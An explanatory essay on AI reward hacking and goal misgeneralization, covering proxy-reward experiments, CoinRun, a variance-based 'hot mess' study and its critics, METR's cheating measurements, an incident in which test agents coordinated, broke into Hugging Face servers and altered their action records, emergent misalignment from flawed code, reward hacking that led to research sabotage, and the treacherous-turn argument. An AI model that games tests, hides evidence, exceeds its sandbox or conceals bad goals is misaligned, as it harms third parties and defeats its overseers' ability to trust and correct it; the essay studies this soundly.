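Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for the harder kind of trick in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained each agent on a proxy reward, the score that stands in for what the designers want, and measured its true reward, the researchers' own definition of success, which was not used in training. They built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, including road traffic and epidemic response. They varied the agents' ability mainly by changing network size, but also by changing the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

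In the traffic example, an agent controls a car that is joining a motorway. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, while the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose there are ten cars. If the agent's car merges and everyone slows to 80 kilometres an hour, the average is 80. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine can travel at 100, and the average is 90. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the agent's car never finishes its journey. Small networks merged, but larger ones learned to stop.

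The change was an abrupt one, of the kind Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, in which the agent reaches a level of ability where its behaviour shifts and its true reward drops sharply. The true reward fell in five of their nine cases, and four of those falls were phase transitions. In the four cases where it didn't fall, the proxy was still faulty.

They also sorted the faults into three types. A proxy may measure the right things but give them the wrong weights, for example by giving sudden acceleration too little weight relative to travel time. It may measure the wrong thing, such as average speed when the aim is a short journey. Or it may cover too small an area, such as only the stretch of road near the junction. The cleaning robot's camera has this last fault, because it sees the top of the rug but not the floor underneath.

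The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty and tested them in small simulations, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real scores go wrong. But the experiments do show that a system can keep working despite errors large enough to matter. In the traffic example, the larger networks were worse for the driver on the slip road because they were better at the task they had been given.

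A theoretical paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how the same damage can build up gradually. It treats the reward for an answer as a mixture of a true part, q, and an irrelevant part, s, which people happened to reward in the training data:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches what people want. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r / λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimization.

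Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and α is one half. People would accept the first answer 80 percent of the time, and its irrelevant part is 0.2, so its reward is 0.5. They would accept the second only 40 percent of the time, but its irrelevant part is 0.9, so its reward is 0.65. Before training, people accept 60 percent of the model's answers. With weak optimization, at λ = 1, they accept between 58 and 59 percent. With strong optimization, at λ = 0.05, the model gives the second answer 95 percent of the time, and people accept only 42 percent. The reward function is the same in both cases, but a developer who tried only weak optimization would hardly have noticed its fault.

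### A coin that moved

In the traffic experiment, the proxy was wrong from the start. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent that was trained with a correct score. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

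The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the coin was in the middle of a level, the agent typically ignored it.

An untrained agent would also miss most of the coins, but it would miss them wherever they were. An agent has to reach the end of a level reliably before anyone can tell that it has learned to head for the wall instead of the coin. More practice on the same levels would make it better at reaching the wall, but wouldn't teach it to prefer the coin.

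Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training made agents less likely to ignore the coin. They trained a series of agents, each with a different proportion of levels in which the coin's position was random. In the 2022 experiment, scattering the coins across the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that could find a coin anywhere. CoinRun is therefore an encouraging example, although the developers had to know that the coin's position mattered. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an attempt that relied on less knowledge. The algorithm kept learning on the new levels without any information about reward there, and the agent reportedly learned to pursue the coin.

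These experiments varied the training levels, not the agent's ability. They show that an agent can keep its skill but fail to pursue the intended goal. They don't show whether a larger network would choose the coin more or less often.

### Splitting an error in two

The CoinRun agent makes the same mistake again and again. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure how much of the error of modern language models is of this repeated kind, and how that changes with ability. The repeated part is the bias, and the rest is the variance:

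error = bias² + variance

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance divided by the total error across all the questions. One version uses the Brier score, a standard way of scoring predictions, and is simple enough to calculate by hand.

If a question has four possible answers and A is correct, (1, 0, 0, 0) represents the correct answer and (0, 1, 0, 0) represents a reply of B. The error of a reply is its squared distance from the correct answer, so a correct reply has an error of 0 and any wrong reply has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. The bias is the squared distance between the average of the model's replies and the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance of the replies from their average.

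Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, four times in ten and answers B the other six. Its average reply is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Each B reply has an error of 2, so the average error is 1.2. The variance is the remaining 0.48, or 40 percent of the average error. The table compares this model with three others.

| Replies in ten attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Variance's share |
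|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The two models in the middle are equally accurate, and the one that spreads its wrong replies over three answers has the higher variance share, as we would expect. The model in the last row gives only one wrong answer, B, yet 90 percent of its error counts as variance. Whenever a model alternates between the right answer and one particular wrong answer, variance's share of the error equals the model's accuracy on that question. A high share may therefore mean only that the model usually gets the question right, and doesn't show that its wrong answers differ from one another.

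The same holds for the programming tasks, where the researchers recorded which tests a model's code passed in each of 30 runs. For any single test, variance's share is the fraction of runs that passed it. The measure can't detect whether all the failing runs failed because the model took the same forbidden shortcut.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested models that were current in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered exam questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, fixed real software in 500 programming tasks, and responded to questions such as whether they would accept being shut down. For the exam questions, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples, with three attempts for each set. They also let the leading models give a probability for every answer,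 so that the models didn't have to guess when unsure.

Variance's share could grow with longer reasoning simply because models tend to reason for longer about harder questions. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length of reasoning, or at the median number of actions for programming. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, so its answers gave no evidence of a settled aim of staying switched on.

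Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and, except for Sonnet 4, slightly reduced variance's share. The researchers think a larger budget may give a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. The reduction was much smaller than the increase when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

The experiment on model size used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned. Accuracy rose with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so its share of the error tended to rise with size on those questions but not on the easy ones. The Gemma 3 family behaved similarly, but the Llama 3 family did not show this rise on the general-knowledge test. Reasoning length predicted consistency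 better than model size did.

A larger model may have both less bias and less variance than a smaller one, even if variance makes up a higher share of its error. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and a large one has 0.1 and 0.2, variance's share of the error rises from 40 to 67 percent while the total error falls by 70 percent.

Another of their experiments tested whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to reach it reliably. The researchers generated 20,000 routes towards the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl whose sides were much steeper in some directions than in others, and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. Then they let each network choose its own route for 2,048 steps. Larger networks finished nearer the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that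 they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

This is encouraging for cases where the training data makes the goal clear. But every example route in the bowl experiment led to the right place, whereas the CoinRun training levels were equally consistent with two goals. The bowl experiment therefore can't show which goal a network would learn from data that fits more than one.

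The researchers also reduced variance by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the third row of the table, averaging ten replies would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and its share of the total error from 60 to 13 percent. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

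### What critics made of the measure

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. They compared such failures to industrial accidents. Much of the criticism is about whether their measurements support this forecast.

A writer known as RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the share of a model's error due to variance can't support the paper's conclusion. If a model's variance is a thousandth and its bias a millionth, almost all its error is variance, but we can't infer from that what the model would do with power. A rock is perfectly consistent by the same measure. He also complained that the paper's abstract stressed the settings where larger models were less consistent, when the overall results were mixed.

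One author accepted part of this in the discussion below the post. The author said that "coherence" was a confusing word, because it can also mean making few errors or acting consistently within a single attempt, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. In their own summary, the authors call the relationship between coherence and model intelligence inconsistent, and the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

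A defender of the study argued that the measure is still relevant. A highly capable system with a wrong objective would usually find the best way to pursue it and do much the same thing each time, as the CoinRun agent does. If capable systems fail mostly in inconsistent ways, that is some evidence that they are not pursuing a wrong objective. RobertM replied that a deceptive system would behave well during testing, so its measured errors could look like innocent mistakes. The defender's argument is reasonable for systems that pursue a wrong objective openly, but it has little force for systems that wait until they are no longer being tested, and the study didn't test for those.

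Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This player would score as highly inconsistent on the measure. The objection doesn't affect the exam results, because the questions have fixed right answers, but it does mean those results are a poor guide to systems that compete with people.

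Harder tasks could just as well have lowered variance's share of the error, because a model that never passes a difficult test has zero variance on it. The finding about difficulty therefore isn't trivial, although one reader thought it was because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever model produces it. If so, the greater inconsistency of long attempts would come from the questions and not from the models. The correlation between length and inconsistency would still help predict errors, but it would be weaker evidence about how future models will think.

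In the study's theoretical argument, Hägele and colleagues note that systems which optimize a fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all the systems that change over time, and conclude that nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, and developers have built those. The argument has the same weakness as the claim that almost any program crashes, which is that developers don't choose systems at random. Companies are also making a considerable effort to build systems that can carry out long projects.

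The study also reports an older survey of human opinion, which adds little. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked some people to rank 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explains their behaviour. Only 15 people took part, including the four who drew up the lists. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* replied that humans may be a mess but still build roads and helicopters, and that a system good at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a mess.

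*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a more useful way to tell failures apart. Its author suspects that many inconsistent errors on long tasks occur because a model loses track of something it read earlier. To test this, researchers could repeat the relevant instruction just before the model acts and see whether the error disappears. If it doesn't, they could let the model ask for more information. Errors that remain after both changes would be more likely to come from a wrong objective. The author expects few to remain, but hasn't run the tests.

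### Which failures shrink?

Failures to learn anything become rarer as methods improve, and developers have also avoided many of them by changing the order of training. Irpan suggested in 2018 that reinforcement learning might work better as a final step, after a network had already learned from examples. Developers now train reasoning models this way, so reinforcement learning starts with a network that can already do a great deal. The random seed still matters, but in a different way. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues in which models that differed only in their seed had identical overall accuracy but could disagree on 70 percent of individual predictions.

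Occasional errors keep causing failures because people give more reliable systems longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It has about an even chance of completing a task with 69 steps. If it improves to 99.9 percent, it has about an even chance of completing one with 693. But if people then give it tasks with 700 steps, it will fail about as often as it used to on 69-step tasks. Each failure may also waste more work, because the agent has done more by the time it fails.

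Some consistent errors may become harder to catch as models improve, even if no model has a wrong objective. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that larger models tend to share more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that this similarity makes one model less useful for checking another. As with the separately written programs, a vote among strong models could fail on the questions where people most need it.

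Failures caused by a wrong objective do not shrink in the same way, since training corrects only errors that lower the score. In the traffic experiment, larger networks even exploited a fault that smaller ones did not. Fixing these failures meant changing the score in the traffic experiment and the training levels in CoinRun.

Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias again:

bias = bias from imperfect learning + bias from a wrong score

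They believe that the scores in their own tasks were sound, so their results mainly concern variance and imperfect learning. Where a score is poor, they worry that the error it causes will dominate as greater ability removes the rest, which is their reason for giving more attention to reward hacking. The size of this error depends on the fault, since four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty proxies did not lower the true reward at all.

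## Did the failures of weaker systems foretell those of stronger ones?

Experiments that vary an agent's ability show how its failures change on one task in a simulation, but they can't show whether someone who knew only the weak systems of 2016 could have foreseen how the strong ones of 2026 would fail. We can judge that by comparing what researchers observed or forecast early on with what happened later, as long as we also count the failures that surprised them.

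### What was on record by 2020

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues sorted the accidents they expected by where in the process things go wrong. They asked how designers could ensure that a cleaning robot does no damage while pursuing its goal, doesn't game its reward, respects aims that are impractical to check often, avoids disastrous actions while exploring, and behaves sensibly in unfamiliar surroundings. They believed several trends in the field would make these problems more pressing.

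Six months later, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a real case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people would try to win by finishing first. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players.

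The team had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent could steer and time its turns, but it used these abilities for something other than racing. It was a near-working system with the wrong objective, and its scores alone would have made it look like an excellent racer.

Researchers at DeepMind (2020) later explained the fault as one of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best. Designers can prevent this by choosing a measure of progress, Φ, and rewarding each step by

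Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

If we ignore any discount for delay, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses exactly as much as it gained, so it earns nothing by circling in the lagoon. The targets in CoastRunners didn't work this way, because hitting one always added points.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind combined several smaller lists of similar cases into a master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Bista describes it as dozens of real cases from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. Krakovna wanted clear hacks, so she left out solutions that were merely poor, such as a robot that spins on the spot. The list also excludes systems that did what their designers wanted. It is good evidence that learning systems exploit faulty scores in many settings, but we can't tell from it how often they do so. Irpan's impression in 2018 was that agents got stuck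 in local optima much more often than they exploited faulty scores.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways of counting

METR, a nonprofit research group, tests AI models on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results, METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

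In June, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it treats such attempts.

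| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so we can learn very little from that row. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

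An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 percent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70 percent of the time and its horizon is longer than 50 hours. If the evaluators discard the four attempts that involved cheating, the model has solved three of the remaining six, and its horizon is 50 hours.

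METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, measures how much legitimate work a model delivers under the test conditions. But it doesn't distinguish pursuing the wrong objective from lacking ability, and a model that cheated might have solved the task if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success credits the model with ability it may not have, because finding an answer key takes less skill than writing the program, or at least different skill. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, discarding them makes it look more capable than it is.

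METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the general trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It also warned that how often a model cheats can depend on the exact wording of its instructions.

The boat had caused the same trouble for OpenAI's racing benchmark ten years earlier. In both cases, researchers used a score to measure ability, and the system raised the score in a way that made it useless as a measure. However, the boat's game had no rule against circling, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that its tasks disallowed. METR also observed that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. The 2016 case gave researchers good reason to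 expect that later systems would game benchmarks, but hardly any reason to expect that they would hide it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many worked together, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

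OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorization. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so at most about 6 percent took part in the exchange. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, attributed roughly 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

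According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

Accounts of the agents' motives changed over the summer. Here "motive" means the purpose an agent gave in the reasoning it wrote while working. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a general way to produce the required proof by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to reject proof obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.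 Some agents had other reasons, such as finding solutions to their own tasks. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The disagreement matters less here because both accounts describe agents trying to get a passing mark for work they hadn't been able to do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some were impossible because the weakness that the task specified couldn't be used to break into the software.

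The investigators had an unusually large body of evidence, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable, so their figures are approximate. They also looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July, so their account of the motive may not hold for what the agents did later.

OpenAI's account uses the CoastRunners boat to illustrate the history of reward hacking. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a system again pursued a passing mark by means its designers didn't want. But the boat's behaviour raised its score, whereas the agents' attack on Hugging Face didn't improve theirs, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were worried about. They had learned of the check from published material about the test and wrongly believed OpenAI would use it. A designer who searched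 OpenAI's scoring rule for loopholes might have found the first cheat, but would have found nothing in the rule that rewarded a break-in.

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. The boat clearly illustrates only reward hacking. Because it was alone in the lagoon, its behaviour could not have shown that agents might recruit one another.

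The attack surprised even an expert who knew the more recent record. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when she began the investigation. She had expected a few separate escapes, or a group of agents created by one original agent, and didn't foresee the scale. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and had assumed that the agents wanted answer keys. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they put great effort into altering the records of their actions. By her account, a typical reward hack six months earlier involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file it wasn't supposed to see.

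Cotra felt that, compared with those hacks, the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is a personal judgment on a scale nobody has defined. A commenter suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating or hiding information had become useful for that. By this account, the agents' aim was similar to the boat's, but they had far more ways to pursue it.

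Much closer warnings came from OpenAI's own training runs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI later found that rates of elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication had risen during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Someone who had understood the events of May would have had a good chance of predicting those of July, including the coordination, whereas someone who knew only about the boat would have had very little chance.

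### Bad code and praise for Nazis

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the research group Truthful AI published *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes a result they found by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. When the researchers asked the trained model how well it was aligned, it gave itself 40 out of 100. They then asked it about other things. Its answers praised Nazis, said that AIs should rule the world, and advised someone who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

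The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs Truthful AI, describes two comparisons that helped the researchers find the cause. The effect disappeared when they replaced the flawed code with sound code, and mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example to teach a class on computer security. It therefore seems to matter that the answers in the training data put unsuspecting users at risk.

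The researchers also ran what Evans calls a little survey. They asked people to predict the outcome without revealing that they already had a surprising result. The respondents didn't expect it, and Evans knew of no theory that had predicted it. A small, informal survey can't establish what the whole field believed, but it is better evidence than people's recollections because the respondents made their predictions before they knew the answer.

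Some people who worry about AI reply that they always expected training to have strange and unwanted effects, and that this is one of them. They may have been right to expect surprises, but almost any odd result would have fitted a forecast that training will go wrong in some unpredictable way, so this one is little evidence for it.

The same study directly tests whether failures in weaker systems predict failures in stronger ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. A developer who had tried the flawed data on GPT-4o mini first would probably have concluded that the data was harmless apart from the bad code. Evans suspects that a model has to understand why the hidden flaws are bad for the user before it can generalize from them, though he doesn't claim to have a full explanation. Later experiments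 weaken the contrast somewhat. Other training data based on a similar idea also affected weaker models, and training on bad medical or financial advice produced malicious answers 40 percent of the time.

None of the early examples of specification gaming is much like this, because no score was involved. The researchers deliberately trained the model to imitate bad answers, and it did. The failure was that it also behaved badly on subjects other than code. The closest earlier experiment is CoinRun, where the training also fit two different goals. Here, answers with hidden flaws fit both a narrow rule about code and a general disposition to harm people. But the CoinRun agent could show its mistake only by running past a coin, whereas GPT-4o could apply the general disposition to questions about marriage and politics.

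### From cheating to sabotage

Anthropic's study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) connected the two kinds of failure. The researchers tested whether the spread that Betley's group had found would also occur in training like Anthropic's own. They used a Claude model and programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, some with loopholes that let a model score highly without doing the work. Before reinforcement learning began, they also gave the model documents that described such hacks, as Yudelson and Ivanov explain in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

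After the model learned to cheat, it behaved badly in ways that no task had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious actors. When the researchers asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real aim was to get as much reward as possible, then replied that it wanted to be helpful. When they had it work on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. The researchers could prevent or reduce this behavior by stopping the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting.

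The record from 2016 would lead one to expect the cheating but not the sabotage, and two later studies disagree about how readily cheating leads to sabotage. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result in 2026 with openly available models. Yudelson and Ivanov report that those models cheated consistently but became misaligned only sometimes, at rates of about 4 to 12 percent in the best cases, and that the rates varied a good deal with the random seed.

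Yudelson and Ivanov then trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, without first giving them any documents about hacks. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In one set of tasks, they had tried to ensure that no single trick would always work, but both models found one that did. The models still scored about zero on six tests of broader misalignment taken from the Anthropic study, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after the training. Strict instructions never to cheat, which the models learned to ignore, made no difference.

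This result gives reason to doubt that every gamed score is a step towards something worse. It doesn't refute the Anthropic study, because the models, tasks and preparation all differed. Both models also became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. They suspect that documents about reward hacking may encourage a model to treat it as one trait, possibly one that goes with a malicious character. They also admit that their own training may have been too short or too narrow.

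Descriptions of cheating may shape how a model interprets it, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that friendlier descriptions did not protect a model against broader misalignment. The researchers used about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, one of which opens with the CoastRunners boat. They then rewarded the model for cheating on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong.

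### Were the matches chosen afterwards?

A sceptic could object that all these comparisons start from a recent failure and look back for an old one like it. Suppose a collection has 60 early cases, each with a 5 percent chance of resembling a given new failure closely enough for somebody to call it a match. If the resemblances are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. Finding a forerunner for the Hugging Face incident is therefore unsurprising, and OpenAI's use of the boat as an illustration is not a successful prediction.

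The objection is weaker against forecasts that researchers published in advance. Amodei and colleagues wrote about gamed rewards before OpenAI described the boat, and they expected the problem to grow with more complicated rewards and longer tasks. They would have been wrong if reward hacking had faded as models improved, as crashes do. They deserve little credit for having a category that fits, because almost any accident falls under one of their five broad problems, but they deserve more for predicting that reward hacking would grow.

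Part of the objection also doesn't apply to METR's result. METR gave a standard set of tasks to a series of models and compared how often they cheated, rather than picking out a curious example. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. But one high rate doesn't establish a trend, particularly when the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

Reports from companies and researchers who train models give some idea of how common the problem has become. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that repeatedly completed software repair tasks by finding and using the published repair. The developers had another agent search their training tasks for loopholes, and kept closing them until it could find no more. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied existing solutions from a project's history or from spare copies of the code. *Avalon-M1*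 (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of tasks during a single training run. Some of those fixes were to tasks that were simply broken, such as problems whose statements were empty, so the figure is not a count of hacks. But it comes from an audit of every collection in the run, which makes it much better evidence of frequency than a list of striking cases.

One part of the early forecast can be supported without any examples. The paper that gave the example of the robot and the three rooms, which also appeared as *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, contains a more general result. The paper proves that if an agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a score can be safe from gaming only if either it or the true reward is constant. (This leaves aside a score that ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does.)

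When a robot's behaviour is partly random, counting clean rooms can favour the worse robot, even in the three-room example where that score seemed safe. There, a clean attic was worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten. The second robot scores higher because it cleans 1.1 rooms a day on average instead of 1. But its work is worth only 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.15 a day on average, compared with 2 for the first robot. Some conflict between score and aim is therefore almost unavoidable, though it needn't do any harm. A robot that got the highest possible score would clean all three rooms, which is what the owner wants.

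Some forecasts were more optimistic, and they should be tested too. Kruel expected software to keep getting better at doing what people mean. The break-in counts against this, because some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then took part anyway. Clark and Amodei thought in 2016 that learning from human examples, or a very small amount of human feedback, might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. Both methods are now standard in training language models. They probably help explain why the models usually do as people ask, but they have not ended reward hacking.

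The July incident only partly fits Hägele and colleagues' forecast of failures that resemble industrial accidents. The agents got in each other's way, and the great majority of those OpenAI launched never joined in. But hundreds of them worked for days towards the same goal, which is hard to describe as an accident. A single incident can't refute a claim about what most failures will look like, and people notice a coordinated break-in more readily than thousands of muddled attempts at ordinary work.

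Evidence from future models may be harder to interpret. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but it means that a drop in visible failures would not be clear evidence for either side. METR writes that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether the drop was genuine, which ordinary pre-release testing does not give them.

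## Can harmless failures prepare developers for irreversible ones?

METR's concern that later models may learn to avoid detection is part of a larger disagreement. So far, developers have been able to correct a faulty system and run it again, as OpenAI's team did after finding the reversed sign. Some researchers expect a future system to be strong enough to stop people from correcting it, so that a malignant failure, in Bostrom's sense, would leave nobody a second attempt. Others accept that such a system may be built but think experience with correctable ones will have prepared its developers.

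The reference entry *context disaster* compares early testing to drawing apples from a barrel. If apples drawn at random are all sound, we have a statistical reason to expect more sound apples from that barrel. They may also be evidence about another barrel, but only if the two are alike. In a context disaster, an AI's good behaviour during development does not carry over once it is smarter or has been released. The two sides disagree about how closely development resembles those later conditions.

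### Good behaviour from a weak system

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect harmless failures to differ from irreversible ones. In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. The argument assumes that the AI has a goal its developers would reject, and that it can work out that they would change the goal or switch the AI off if they knew. It also assumes that the AI can give up a gain now for a larger one later, and can judge, at least roughly, whether it is strong enough yet.

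If all four are true, early good behaviour is poor evidence, because an AI with a bad goal produces it as reliably as one with a good goal. Let g be the probability, before any testing, that the goal is good, and let h be the probability that an AI with a bad goal manages to hide it. An AI with a good goal always behaves well in this simple case. After the AI has behaved well, the probability that its goal is good is

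g / (g + (1 − g) × h)

If h is 0.2, good behaviour raises the probability from 50 to 83 percent. If h is 0.99, the probability stays at about 50 percent, however many tests the AI passes by the same concealment.

Bostrom also imagines how the record might mislead people. In his scenario, driverless vehicles crash less often as AI improves, and the public concludes that smarter machines are safer. That conclusion would be correct for prototype failures and occasional errors, which do become rarer with ability, but it would not cover a machine that avoids crashes while pursuing a bad goal.

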